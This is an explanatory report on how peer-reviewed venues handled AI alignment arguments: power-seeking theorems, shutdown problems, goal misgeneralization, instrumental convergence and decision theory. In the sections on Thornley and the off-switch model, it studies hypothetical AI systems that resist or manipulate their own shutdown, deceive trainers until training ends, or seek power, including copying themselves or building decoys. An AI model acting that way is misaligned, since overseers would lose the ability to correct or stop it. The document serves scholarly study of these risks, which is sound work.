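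The post objects that "most" normally means more than half of all possibilities, weighted by some broad and reasonable prior, whereas Turner and his co-authors counted reassignments of one reward function at a time. It comes close to calling this circular. Its author then tried to build a suitable prior in two ways, but both attempts led back to the uniform distribution over rewards. The criticism is fair as a point about ordinary language, but the failed attempts show that Turner and his co-authors faced a real mathematical difficulty. They conceded in a footnote that some reassignments might be more likely in practice than others.

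John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, reviewed Turner's forum post for LessWrong's retrospective on the best posts of 2019. This is probably the review adamShimi later remembered as the most useful recent feedback on the forum. Wentworth thought the post was excellent and its definition of power basically right, but he objected to treating each state of the world as a single object with no parts. He began his alternative with the example of a strategy game, where players can build and destroy many things, but in the long run what matters is mainly how many resources they have. Anyone who wants to influence something far away therefore has to compete for the same few variables. Wentworth thought that whether a world has this feature determines whether instrumental convergence holds there.

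Turner agreed at once. He wrote that he always hoped for reviews like this on his academic papers but rarely got reviewers who clearly understood the work, though he had received several such reviews that year.

Wentworth's criticism bears on AI risk, because anyone applying the theorem has to know what the extra end states correspond to in the real world. But he focused on the environment rather than on whether trained systems behave like optimal agents. Other forum readers asked more directly what the theorem implied about AI. One pointed out that the same mathematics could be presented as good news, because if optimal agents keep their options open, they should avoid irreversible changes. The commenter concluded that theorems so open to interpretation shouldn't change people's minds much.

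Another commenter thought nobody should cite the paper as formal proof of a core alignment argument or use it for outreach, even if NeurIPS accepted it. In this commenter's reading, the paper dealt with only one instrumental goal, self-preservation. An early version had also claimed that far-sighted optimal agents would usually acquire resources, but a later version reduced that to a conjecture. Turner strongly disagreed with nearly all of this and pointed to the cautions in the paper.

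The conference reviewers could raise such concerns in the limitations and societal impact field of that year's NeurIPS review form. But they could accept the theorem without deciding whether it applied to any machine that people might build. The forum commenters mostly argued about that question rather than the proofs.

### The sequel and Turner's second thoughts

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) tried to close part of the gap in a second NeurIPS paper. They conceded that trained agents may fall far short of maximising reward, and replaced optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. Roughly, a decision procedure is retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one outcome to many others.

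In the example with two buttons, suppose an agent picks an end state at random but is ten times as likely to pick its target as any other. The agent goes left 10 times out of 13 if its target is the off state, and right 12 times out of 13 if its target is one of the three on the right. So for three of the four possible targets, it is more likely to go right than left, even though it is far from optimal. Turner and Tadepalli found a similar tendency in a wide range of procedures, and applied their results to agents that learn to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

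Their theorem covers more ways an AI system might choose, but it still counts possible targets regardless of which ones developers would select. Careful developers could consistently pick the unusual ones.

In May 2023 Turner put a warning at the top of his original forum post. He still thought its narrow technical claims were correct, but he now called it "practically irrelevant to alignment" and expected it to harm readers' intuitions. His main objection, which critics also raise against Cohen's *AI Magazine* paper, was that a trained network need not adopt reward as its goal. Turner preferred the sequel, which had moved away from optimal policies and treated reward more realistically.

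Two years after NeurIPS accepted the paper, its author rejected the step from the theorem to real AI systems. The reviewers hadn't made a mistake, because the theorem is true and the published text warned against reading too much into it. But a reader who took the acceptance as an endorsement of the whole argument for AI risk would have been misled. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* examines the step from theorem to real systems from a philosopher's point of view.

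### Inferring what people want

NeurIPS had accepted a different sort of alignment argument three years before Turner's. One proposal for making AI safe is to have a machine infer what people want from what they do. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, argued on the forums in 2017 that behaviour alone isn't enough for this, because people make mistakes. Inferring someone's preferences requires knowing how they fall short of rationality, which in turn requires knowing their preferences.

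Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who later joined Ngo's paper, turned this into *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They split an explanation of behaviour into a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions. An explanation fits if p(R) = π, where π is the person's observed behaviour, but far too many explanations fit. For example, someone who loses at chess may want to win but play badly, want to lose and play well, or want nothing and move the pieces out of habit.

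Preferring the simplest explanation won't reliably lead the machine to the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. For any fitting pair, running the planner p on the reward R produces the behaviour, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. A program for the behaviour needs only a few extra lines to produce an absurd explanation, such as that the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do, or that they are perfectly irrational and want the reverse. These absurd explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.

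The paper concluded that the machine needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which it can't get from the behaviour it observes. This was the central claim of the forum argument, and the referees received it with definitions and a proof. Unlike Turner's theorem, it didn't need an idealised agent to stand in for a future AI system, because it was about the evidence available to any observer.

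The referees didn't have to judge whether advanced AI would learn its goals by watching people, or how much harm would follow if it got them wrong. A designer can supply some of the missing assumptions, for example by telling the machine that people regret their mistakes, but the theorem doesn't establish how hard it would be to supply enough of them.

NeurIPS was well placed to review this. Machine-learning researchers had been working since about 2000 on inferring rewards from behaviour, so the organisers could find reviewers who knew the problem and would care about a flaw in a standard approach to it. Armstrong and Mindermann added a proof, but it proved the claim Armstrong had already made informally. Of the papers that reached a big machine-learning conference before 2022, theirs is probably the best evidence against the capacity claim.

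### A short version of *Logical Induction*

Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley non-profit that had long worked on AI risk, released *Logical Induction* in 2016. They had posted earlier ideas about the same problem on a small research forum that preceded the Alignment Forum. A shorter version of the paper was published in 2017, four years before adamShimi described *Logical Induction* as the kind of work that academic venues were reluctant to take.

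Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no real reasoner does. For example, a sensible person who can't compute a very distant digit of π would say there is a 10% chance that it is a 7, although the answer is already fixed. Garrabrant and his co-authors wanted a rule for what such estimates should look like.

"Logical Induction" describes a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement turns out to be true, and its price is the probability the reasoner currently assigns to the statement. Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing statements of the form "this digit is a 7" at 30 cents. A trader who sells a share in each will pay out one dollar about one time in ten and earn about 20 cents a share on average. The reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if no trader who can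 compute their strategy reasonably quickly can make unlimited profits by trading while risking only a limited amount.

"Logical Induction" describes an algorithm that meets the criterion and proves that many good properties follow from the criterion. For example, the reasoner's probabilities converge and become consistent with one another in the limit, and it learns to recognise patterns in mathematics before it can prove them. The algorithm is far too slow to run on anything interesting.

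The short version appeared in 2017 at Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge (TARK), a refereed conference for logicians, economists and computer scientists. It was about 15 pages long, compared with more than a hundred for the original. The referees could judge whether the criterion made sense and whether the main results were interesting without believing anything about AI risk.

The review did not consider why the alignment researchers wanted the theory. They hoped it would help them understand how a powerful AI system could reason about itself and trust its own future conclusions. A logician with no interest in AI could have accepted the paper without asking whether the theory would make any system safer. This fits adamShimi's worry that good reviewers would pass over the alignment question, but not the broader claim that nobody in academia could assess the work. The researchers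 found a suitable venue within a year by going to a specialised conference instead of a famous one, though they had to leave out most of the paper.

### Learned goals in video games

*Risks from Learned Optimization*, adamShimi's other example, had to wait longer, and only part of its argument reached referees through the experiments that followed. Evan Hubinger and four co-authors posted it in 2019 on arXiv and, in instalments, on the Alignment Forum. Their argument has several steps:

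- training can produce a system that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective;
- that objective can differ from the one the trainers used, because the two agreed on everything that happened in training;
- such a system may turn to deceptive alignment, behaving well only until training is over.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Lauro Langosco, David Krueger (who also wrote *Publish or perish*) and three colleagues, tested something close to the middle step. They first posted it in 2021, and ICML accepted it in 2022. One experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" therefore earned the same reward, and the agent could not learn from training which was intended.

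The researchers then moved the coin. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Another agent, trained with the cheese always in the top right corner of a maze, still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. The same paper described an agent that collected keys it didn't need, an example Ngo and his co-authors later cited. Langosco and his colleagues called this kind of failure goal misgeneralization.

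An ICML reviewer could check by the usual standards whether the agent kept its skills, whether a different training set would change the result, and whether "going right" was a fair description of what it did. The experiments answered one natural objection to the 2019 paper, that nobody had seen a trained system competently pursue a goal its trainers hadn't intended.

The experiments didn't show that the agents were searching for plans inside their networks, which was the first step of the argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. An agent might run right out of habit, without representing the end of the level as a goal. The experiments also didn't test the last step, deception, because an agent in CoinRun has no representation of being trained. People worried about the argument mainly because of that last step, and ICML's reviewers could accept the video-game paper without judging it.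 ICLR's reviewers did later judge a version of the deception step, when the conference accepted Ngo's position paper.

### What venues accepted before 2022

Acceptances from before 2022 are especially useful for testing the capacity claim, because ChatGPT had not yet made AI risk a mainstream subject. The ICML paper on goal misgeneralization and the second power-seeking paper just miss that cut-off. The 2017 TARK paper, Armstrong and Mindermann's 2018 paper and Turner's 2021 paper all meet it, as do two earlier papers from AAAI workshops. Nate Soares and colleagues presented a mathematical treatment of the shutdown problem in 2015, and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares presented an attempt to formalise instrumental convergence in 2016. The 2016 result assumed that an agent's goals depend on "resources", an assumption that Turner later dropped. Workshops are usually less selective than the main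 conference, so these two papers are weaker evidence.

By 2017 a version of the off-switch argument had appeared in the main programme of IJCAI. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley imagined a robot that is unsure whether its planned action is good for a person. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the robot acts without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it leaves the switch to a person who knows the action's value and stops the robot only when the action is harmful, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. So the robot has a reason to leave the switch alone, because it learns from the person's decision whether the action is harmful.

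Other researchers then published refereed papers disputing the premises. Smitha Milli and colleagues, also at IJCAI in 2017, studied whether a robot should obey a person who isn't perfectly rational. In 2018 Ryan Carey showed, at a conference on AI, ethics and society, that the robot's incentive can vanish if its programmers misdescribe what people might want. He connected this with the difficulties Soares and colleagues had found.

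Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues were academics writing for academic venues, so their work was not a forum post that later passed review. But the disagreement was over whether a machine would let people switch it off, the kind of question that venues supposedly had no reviewers for. Referees at two conferences accepted small mathematical models of it in 2017 and 2018. These acceptances don't show how the same referees would have treated the argument in plain prose.

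## Philosophy journals and the special issue on AI safety

While machine-learning conferences were accepting theorems and experiments, *Philosophical Studies*, a leading general philosophy journal, called for papers for a special issue on AI safety. The call went out on 20 June 2023, submissions were due by 1 November, and articles were appearing online by April 2024.

### A fellowship that led to a journal issue

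The special issue came out of a 2023 programme run by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco. CAIS thought that much of the field's conceptual groundwork remained undone, and it recruited academic philosophers to do some of it. On the programme's web page, *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023*, the organisers called philosophers ideal for this work because they are used to imprecise concepts and to problems with no clear answers. That is nearly the opposite of the capacity claim, at least for philosophy.

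The guest speakers included the philosophers Shelly Kagan and Peter Railton and the alignment researchers Rohin Shah and David Krueger. The fellows wrote eighteen papers, and CAIS credits them with creating the special issue.

One guest editor was Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher who founded the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), according to its *About Us* page. The other was Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, a philosopher at Rutgers University–Newark who had held a CAIS fellowship in 2023, according to his Rutgers profile.

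Issue 7 of volume 182 (2025) is almost certainly the resulting special issue. The Dutch national library's catalogue, Digitale Bibliotheek, lists 22 articles in it, all about AI. It opens with *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025). Seven of the 22 articles have a first author whose work also appears in the fellowship's news bulletins, so about a third of the issue seems to come from people in the programme.

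At least four of the articles were public as drafts before publication. William D'Alessandro argued that AI systems can follow standard moral rules, such as a ban on harming people, without being especially safe. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson proposed building AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. *Instrumental divergence* (Gallow 2024) examined which choices an agent with random desires would tend to make, and *The shutdown problem* (Thornley 2024) worked out when an agent would interfere with its own off switch.

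| Article | Title of the draft | Date CAIS gives for the draft |
|---|---|---|
| D'Alessandro, *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* | *Is Deontological AI Safe?* | 27 May 2023 |
| Goldstein and Robinson, *Shutdown-seeking AI* | *Shutdown-Seeking AI* | 31 May 2023 |
| Gallow, *Instrumental divergence* | *Instrumental Convergence?* | 14 June 2023 |
| Thornley, *The shutdown problem* | *The Shutdown Problem: Three Theorems* | 24 October 2023 |

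The first three drafts were public before the call for papers, so the call probably didn't prompt them, although the fellowship was already under way. Thornley's appeared eight days before the deadline. The journal accepted his paper on 8 April 2024, just over five months after the deadline, and published it online on 19 June. That was somewhat slower than a machine-learning conference, and the complete issue took another year.

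### When an agent will interfere with its shutdown button

Elliott Thornley, then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, took his problem from the 2015 workshop paper by Nate Soares and colleagues. The task is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Soares and his colleagues had mostly considered agents that maximise expected utility, but Thornley wanted results that also covered agents whose preferences can't be summarised in a single number.

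He starts with an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent it from being pressed, or try to get it pressed. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody will press the button if the agent leaves it alone, 10% if the agent tries to prevent the pressing, and 90% if the agent tries to cause it. Its choice affects only these chances, not what happens after the button is pressed or left unpressed.

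According to Thornley's First Theorem, an agent that prefers the future with the button unpressed will reliably try to prevent the pressing, and one that prefers the future with the button pressed will reliably try to cause it. The theorem has six conditions:

- the agent's preference between two gambles doesn't depend on what else is on offer;
- it thinks at least one step ahead and judges its actions by what it expects to follow;
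- it doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has tried to manipulate the button;
- it doesn't mind when probability moves between outcomes it is indifferent between;
- its preferences are transitive, so if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z;
- if it prefers X to Y, it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y.

In outline, the proof relies on the agent not caring whether it has meddled. The agent therefore values the future after a press the same whichever action led to it, and likewise for the future without a press. This means the three actions differ only in the chance of a press, which is 10%, 50% or 90%. An agent that would rather stay on chooses the 10% action, and one that would rather shut down chooses the 90% action.

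Goldstein and Robinson were willing to build the second kind of agent. They thought that an AI system that wanted only to be shut down would switch itself off if it became powerful enough to escape human control. They had to answer the objection that it might threaten or trick people into pressing the shutdown button, which is the behaviour Thornley's theorem predicts.

The First Theorem doesn't apply to an agent with no preference about the button. The Second Theorem makes it hard for a useful agent to lack such a preference if its preferences are also complete, meaning that, of any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. People's preferences are often incomplete. Someone torn between a career in law and one in music may still be torn if the law firm adds £100 to the salary, whereas someone who was exactly indifferent would now choose law. Thornley calls the torn person's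 attitude a preferential gap.

Thornley's example is an agent trained to discover facts. Its life can be short or long, and it can discover between zero and five facts in either, which makes 36 pairs of one short life and one long life. To be useful, the agent should prefer more facts to fewer when the lives are equally long. Suppose it is indifferent between a short life with three facts and a long life with three. It prefers a long life with four facts to a long life with three, so by transitivity it also prefers the long life with four to the short life with three. The agent can therefore be indifferent between each short life and at most one long life. That makes it indifferent in at most six pairs, so it has a preference in at least 30. Since pressing the button shortens its life, it will often have a reason to interfere with the button.

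The First Theorem leaves out what an agent gives up by interfering with the button, so Thornley added a third theorem. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, which takes very little patience. Somebody will press the button tonight unless the agent spends the whole day preventing it. The agent can therefore discover 50 facts today and be shut down, or discover none today and 101 tomorrow. If it is indifferent between shutting down tonight and sitting idle tomorrow before shutting down, it will give up the 50 facts to prevent the shutdown. The general theorem also covers agents that would give something up to cause their own shutdown. In either case, a more patient agent will give up more, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

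Thornley uses the conditions as a checklist for engineers, because an agent that can be trusted not to manipulate the button has to violate at least one of them. Developers could try to train an agent to dislike manipulating the button. But an agent punished for blocking the button might learn only not to block it, and still talk people out of pressing it, build a decoy, or make copies of itself that ignore the button. Even a general dislike of manipulating the button might be too weak when the agent has an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goal. Developers could make the agent impatient, but that would make it somewhat less useful. They could also violate completeness by giving it preferential gaps between lives of different lengths, which Thornley was exploring in a separate paper. He found no condition that an agent could clearly violate while remaining both useful and easy to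 shut down.

A decision theorist could review all of this without having read a forum post. Completeness and transitivity are standard topics in the field, and Thornley borrowed some of his lemmas from the economist Amartya Sen. A reader raised a more practical point in the comments on LessWrong's copy of *The Shutdown Problem*, expecting developers to avoid the problem by training AI systems to follow instructions, including instructions to shut down. In the article, Thornley sets aside the broader idea of building agents that always do what people want, arguing that nobody has found a reliable way to do it.

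*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) later argued that both informal and formal versions of such arguments need substantial extra assumptions and evidence before they can support fears for human survival, and that the technical solutions make AI systems perform noticeably worse. Thornley's theorems are open to the first criticism because they are conditional. A reader can accept all three proofs and still doubt that anyone will build an agent that meets the conditions.

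It is hard to tell what the referees changed. Thornley thanked two anonymous reviewers but didn't describe their comments. He also edited the forum copy after first posting it, so it isn't a reliable record of what he submitted. The current forum copy matches the article almost word for word in the framework and the First Theorem. In a talk in November 2023, Thornley presented only one "simple theorem", although the title of his October draft already referred to three.

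On arXiv, Thornley wrote that his theorems "show" that certain agents will often try to manipulate the button, while in the journal he wrote that they "suggest" it. The journal's word is more accurate, because the step from the theorems to how often an agent will interfere is informal. The change looks like a referee's work, but the forum copy also has "suggest", so he may have chosen the more cautious word himself.

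### What random desires favour

J. Dmitri Gallow, a philosopher at the Australian Catholic University, used decision theory to check Bostrom's argument that instrumental convergence makes catastrophe the default outcome of creating a superintelligent machine. He supposed that an agent is perfectly rational but gets its basic desires at random, and asked which kinds of choice this makes more likely.

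He found three biases, the first towards choices that leave less to chance. In a simple example, an agent has three options. One leads to one outcome for certain, and each of the others leads to a coin toss between two further outcomes. The agent's liking for each of the five outcomes is drawn at random from the same bell curve, centred on zero. A coin toss is worth the average of two draws, which tends to be closer to zero than a single draw, so the certain option is more often the best of the three than either coin toss, and also more often the worst. It is best about 37% of the time instead of 33%.

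The second bias is towards keeping one's present desires, which was on Bostrom's list. Suppose the agent will later choose among three outcomes, and its liking for each is a random number between 0 and 1. If it keeps its desires, it will pick its favourite, which is worth 3/4 on average. If someone replaces its desires with new random ones, its later choice will be arbitrary judged by its present desires, and worth only 1/2 on average.

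The third bias is towards choices that lead to more choices later, as in the power-seeking theorems. Gallow found no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as self-preservation, self-improvement and acquiring resources. He concluded that these biases give at best weak support to the view that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

A bias can be real but too small to matter. If an agent has 1,000 possible plans and one would be catastrophic for people, unbiased random desires would make that plan the best one in about 0.1% of cases. A bias that made it ten times as likely as each of the others would raise the figure to only about 1%. People who agree with Bostrom would object to the starting figure, because they think most ambitious plans, carried far enough, would leave no room for people. That disagreement is about how many of an agent's options are dangerous,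 which the mathematics of random desires can't settle.

One could also argue that self-preservation follows from the third bias, since an agent that stays switched on usually has more choices later. Gallow's result weakens the claim that we should expect catastrophe even if we know nothing about an agent's goals, but it doesn't answer the argument by Ngo and his co-authors that training favours broad goals over narrow ones.

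Gallow had posted a draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, on a forum for comments as part of the CAIS fellowship. The abstracts of the draft and the article open the same way, so he had settled on his question and method before he answered the journal's call. The article's title reveals more of his answer than the draft's did.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025), a later article in the same journal, challenges the second bias by arguing that a rational agent has no need to preserve its goals. Rationality requires people to take the necessary means to the goals they currently have, so someone who gives up the goal of running a marathon isn't irrational for skipping the training. Similarly, an agent that drops a goal doesn't thereby neglect the means to any goal it still has. A defender of Gallow might reply that the agent decides whether to change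 its desires while it still has the old ones.

### Whether friendly editors lowered the bar

An outsider could reasonably suspect the guest editors of favouring their friends. Hendrycks's organisation had trained several of the contributors and helped to fund Thornley's paper. Thornley thanked both editors for discussion and feedback. Kirk-Giannini had written several papers with Goldstein and posted some of their drafts on the Alignment Forum. To see whether these ties mattered, we would want to know who chose the referees for the fellows' papers and how many papers by strangers the editors rejected.

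The editors were willing to publish papers that disagreed with them. Hendrycks had argued in 2023 that natural selection would tend to produce selfish AI systems, which would compete with people for power. In the special issue, Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied that his argument was not convincing as it stood. They compared AI development to the domestication of animals, in which people can breed for docility, but agreed that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be very dangerous.

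Other articles criticised the main arguments for AI risk or the field's plans for reducing it:

- David Thorstad, who had defended peer review on his blog, argued against the hypothesis that AI systems will rapidly improve themselves far beyond human intelligence.
- Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argued that safety measures could do more harm than good. In the abstract on PhilArchive, they reason that if an AI system is bound to fail eventually, measures that delay the failure may let it become more powerful first and do more damage.
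- Sharadin (2025), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, pointed out that Bostrom's argument depends on what it means for an action to promote a goal, and argued that neither of two leading accounts supports the dangerous conclusion.
- Sven Neth revisited the Berkeley model in which a robot lets people switch it off because it is unsure what they want. He argued that the robot might not defer if it doesn't value learning or doubts that it will learn what people really prefer.

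Sharadin and Gallow had both written for the fellowship's programme, so some of the doubts about instrumental convergence came from people CAIS had supported. In their opening article, Harding and Kirk-Giannini also criticised researchers in the field for too often reserving the name "AI safety" for work on catastrophic risks. They argued that it should cover all research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, including bias, misinformation and loss of privacy.

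This is good evidence against the charge that the editors wanted only one conclusion. It is weaker evidence about their standards, because an editor could be lenient with both supporters and critics. Even the harshest critics thought the subject deserved a paper, whereas a regular editor might have rejected all 22 simply because they were about AI risk.

Publications elsewhere provide a little more evidence. By October 2023 the fellowship's news page listed articles in *Inquiry*, the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* and *AI & Society*. *AI & Society* had accepted a paper by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini arguing that AI agents built around language models reduce the risk of existential catastrophe. So members of the group could publish in journals whose editors had no obvious connection with CAIS, including on catastrophic risk.

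Other editors have since asked for similar work. *Philosophical Studies* planned another special issue, on superintelligent robots, and in May 2025 its co-editor John-Stewart Gordon extended the deadline to 31 October (Gordon 2025, *Special Issue Superintelligent Robots*). The paper by Southan and his co-authors was for that issue. *AI and Ethics* took submissions on the ethics, safety and governance of AI agents until 31 May 2026 (Dias 2026, *CFP*). A new open-access journal, *Philosophy of AI*, opened its first volume with a paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne on the ways humanity might survive advanced AI. The journal invited critics to respond, and Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025, *AI Survival Stories*) answered each of them.

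The publisher MDPI had made similar calls before the 2023 one. For a special issue called *The Perils of Artificial Intelligence*, it wanted leading AI safety researchers to write about the problem of controlling AI and the philosophical questions it raises. In a call that closed on 1 December 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, MDPI sought papers on whether people could control, predict and explain superintelligent systems, and welcomed contrarian views. An author with a conceptual argument about superintelligence could therefore have submitted it to MDPI in 2021, though MDPI's journals carry much less prestige among philosophers than *Philosophical Studies* does.

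### Philosophers who post their drafts

Most of these papers are cross-posted drafts rather than forum-born arguments. Their authors had or were working towards doctorates in philosophy, and knew how to write for referees. They used the forums to collect objections before submitting, much as academics use a departmental seminar. In his reference list, Thornley cites Goldstein and Robinson's forthcoming article in the same journal with an Alignment Forum address.

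Thornley's own paper is a borderline case because its question came from alignment researchers but its form of argument came from academic philosophy. It began as half of an entry for the AI Alignment Awards, a prize contest for alignment research, and the people he thanked include Soares and John Wentworth as well as academic philosophers. But he wrote it to interest philosophers and decision theorists in the problem, and he introduced it as an example of "constructive decision theory", the study of how we want artificial agents to behave and how to create agents that do.

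The special issue therefore shows that philosophy referees could assess work on shutdown and instrumental convergence when trained philosophers presented it, but it is weaker evidence of how they would have judged a typical forum post. An independent researcher with the same idea might have been rejected because of unfamiliar terms, missing references or a badly organised paper, and we can't determine from the 22 articles how often that happens.

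The fellowship may also have created some of the reviewing capacity that the issue seems to demonstrate. In 2021 Ryan predicted that people who published safety papers at conferences would later review the next batch. Something similar could happen faster in a small area of philosophy, where a dozen people spending a year on the alignment literature would give an editor several new referees.

### Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI

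Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* did begin outside academia. Carlsmith, who also trained as a philosopher, wrote it for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He shared a draft on the forums in April 2021 and put the report on arXiv in 2022. He divided the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six claims and estimated the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones were true:

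| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| People will be able to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their situation | 65% |
| They will have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the systems people use will seek power and do over a trillion dollars' worth of damage | 65% |
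| This will grow until people have permanently lost nearly all their power | 40% |
| That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The argument contains no theorem or experiment, but its layout makes it easy to review, since a critic can say which number is wrong and why. A critic can also object to the layout. If someone is 90% confident of each of six claims, the product is only 53%, so an author who splits an argument into many steps and sets each probability slightly too low will get a product that is far too low. Soares, who thought the risk was much higher than Carlsmith did, made this kind of objection.

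An academic version took years. Gallow's 2024 article still cites the report as a manuscript, and the Global Priorities Institute's research agenda *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* lists a work by Carlsmith as forthcoming. Carlsmith wrote a shorter version for *Essays on Longtermism*, an Oxford University Press collection whose editors include Thorstad. Editors usually invite chapters for such a book, so inclusion is weaker evidence than acceptance by a journal with anonymous referees. But Thorstad had a low opinion of the argument, so he was hardly a sympathetic editor.

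Academic philosophers had reviewed the full report long before. In 2021 Open Philanthropy asked about a dozen people for written reviews and published most of the reviews under the reviewers' names, with Carlsmith's replies. Four of the reviewers were the philosophers Thorstad, Christian Tarsney, Benjamin Levinstein and David Wallace, and the first three later wrote for the special issue. The reviewers' estimates of the risk ranged from less than one in a million (Thorstad) to more than three in four (Soares), but they could say which of the six claims they doubted. A journal editor could have asked the same philosophers to referee the report that year.

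## A decision theory refused by one journal, and work never submitted

Rejections are harder to study than acceptances because journals publish the papers they accept and keep referees' reports private. Functional decision theory is an exception. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, and Nate Soares developed the theory at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and sent a long paper about it to a philosophy journal. The journal rejected the paper, and one of its referees, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, posted his report on his blog. For ICML's rejection of Ngo's paper, by contrast, we have only the author's side.

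### Choosing the output of a procedure

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) applies its theory to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

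Under causal decision theory, one of the two standard theories, an agent considers only what her action will cause. She can't change what is in the opaque box. If p is the chance that it is full, taking only that box is worth p × $1,000,000 on average. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so she takes both. But the predictor can follow this reasoning too, so an agent who accepts it usually finds the opaque box empty and leaves with $1,000.

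An agent who follows functional decision theory sees her choice as the output of a procedure that the predictor has also worked through. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work, both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither influences the other, and it would be odd to imagine one giving a different answer while the other stayed the same. In the same way, the agent imagines her procedure having a different output and lets the prediction change with it:

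- if the procedure outputs "take one box", the box is 99% likely to be full, and she can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000;
- if it outputs "take both", the box is 1% likely to be full, and she can expect 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

The functional agent takes one box. A causal agent picks the action a with the highest expected value E(V | do(ACT = a)), where V is the value of the outcome and "do" means setting a variable directly and recalculating whatever depends on it. A functional agent picks the a with the highest E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)), where the variable she sets is the output of her decision procedure, given her beliefs P, her observations x and a map G of what depends on what.

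Evidential decision theory, the other standard theory, treats an action as evidence about the world, and it also favours taking one box. It differs from functional decision theory when a correlation has nothing to do with prediction. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people both enjoy smoking and develop cancer. An evidential agent may refuse to smoke because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, while a functional agent smokes because the lesion isn't a prediction of her choice.

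The map G has to record how the world would differ if a mathematical procedure had a different output from its actual one. Yudkowsky and Soares did not know how to work this out from evidence, and they called it perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

### Why alignment researchers wanted it

Functional decision theory grew out of forum discussions. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Wei Dai's 2009 post on updateless decision theory (UDT). In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI recalled that the theory's name originally meant roughly "UDT-ish approaches to decision theory".

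Yudkowsky and Soares expected AI systems to meet copies and predictors of themselves often, because programs are easier to copy and predict than people. A system would face something like Newcomb's problem if its programmers based their own behaviour on what they expected it to do. Bensinger explained in *Comment on decision theory* that MIRI worked on the subject because puzzles about counterfactuals and coordination showed that people did not yet understand what good reasoning is. MIRI did not plan to install the theory in a machine. Rice and Manheim (2022) describe MIRI's wider programme, the design of highly reliable agents, as one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety, and its proponents have defended it in several ways.

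A referee would have learned little of this from the paper. The public version discusses AI in about a paragraph of its conclusion, and the abstract presents the theory as a "normative principle for action", a claim about what makes any agent's choice rational. It was a paper for philosophers, and the journal sent it to a philosopher who works on decision theory.

### What the referee objected to

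In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz wrote that he had recommended letting the authors resubmit after major revisions. The paper had already been through one round of revision and still had serious problems, so the editors rejected it. Schwarz found the rejection understandable, and noted that highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions. He didn't name the journal. His post was online by 19 January 2019, when the first reader commented.

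He kept his disagreement with the theory separate from his reasons for not recommending publication, since published papers rarely convince him. He wrote that a publishable paper should make a significant point, be clear, place its ideas correctly in the literature and support its claims with coherent arguments. He thought this paper made a significant point but failed to meet the other three requirements.

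Schwarz's disagreement is clearest in a case of blackmail. Someone can ruin you but will keep quiet for a single payment of $1, and you are certain you will never face this situation again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. An agent following functional decision theory may refuse, because blackmailers who can predict her seldom target people who would refuse.

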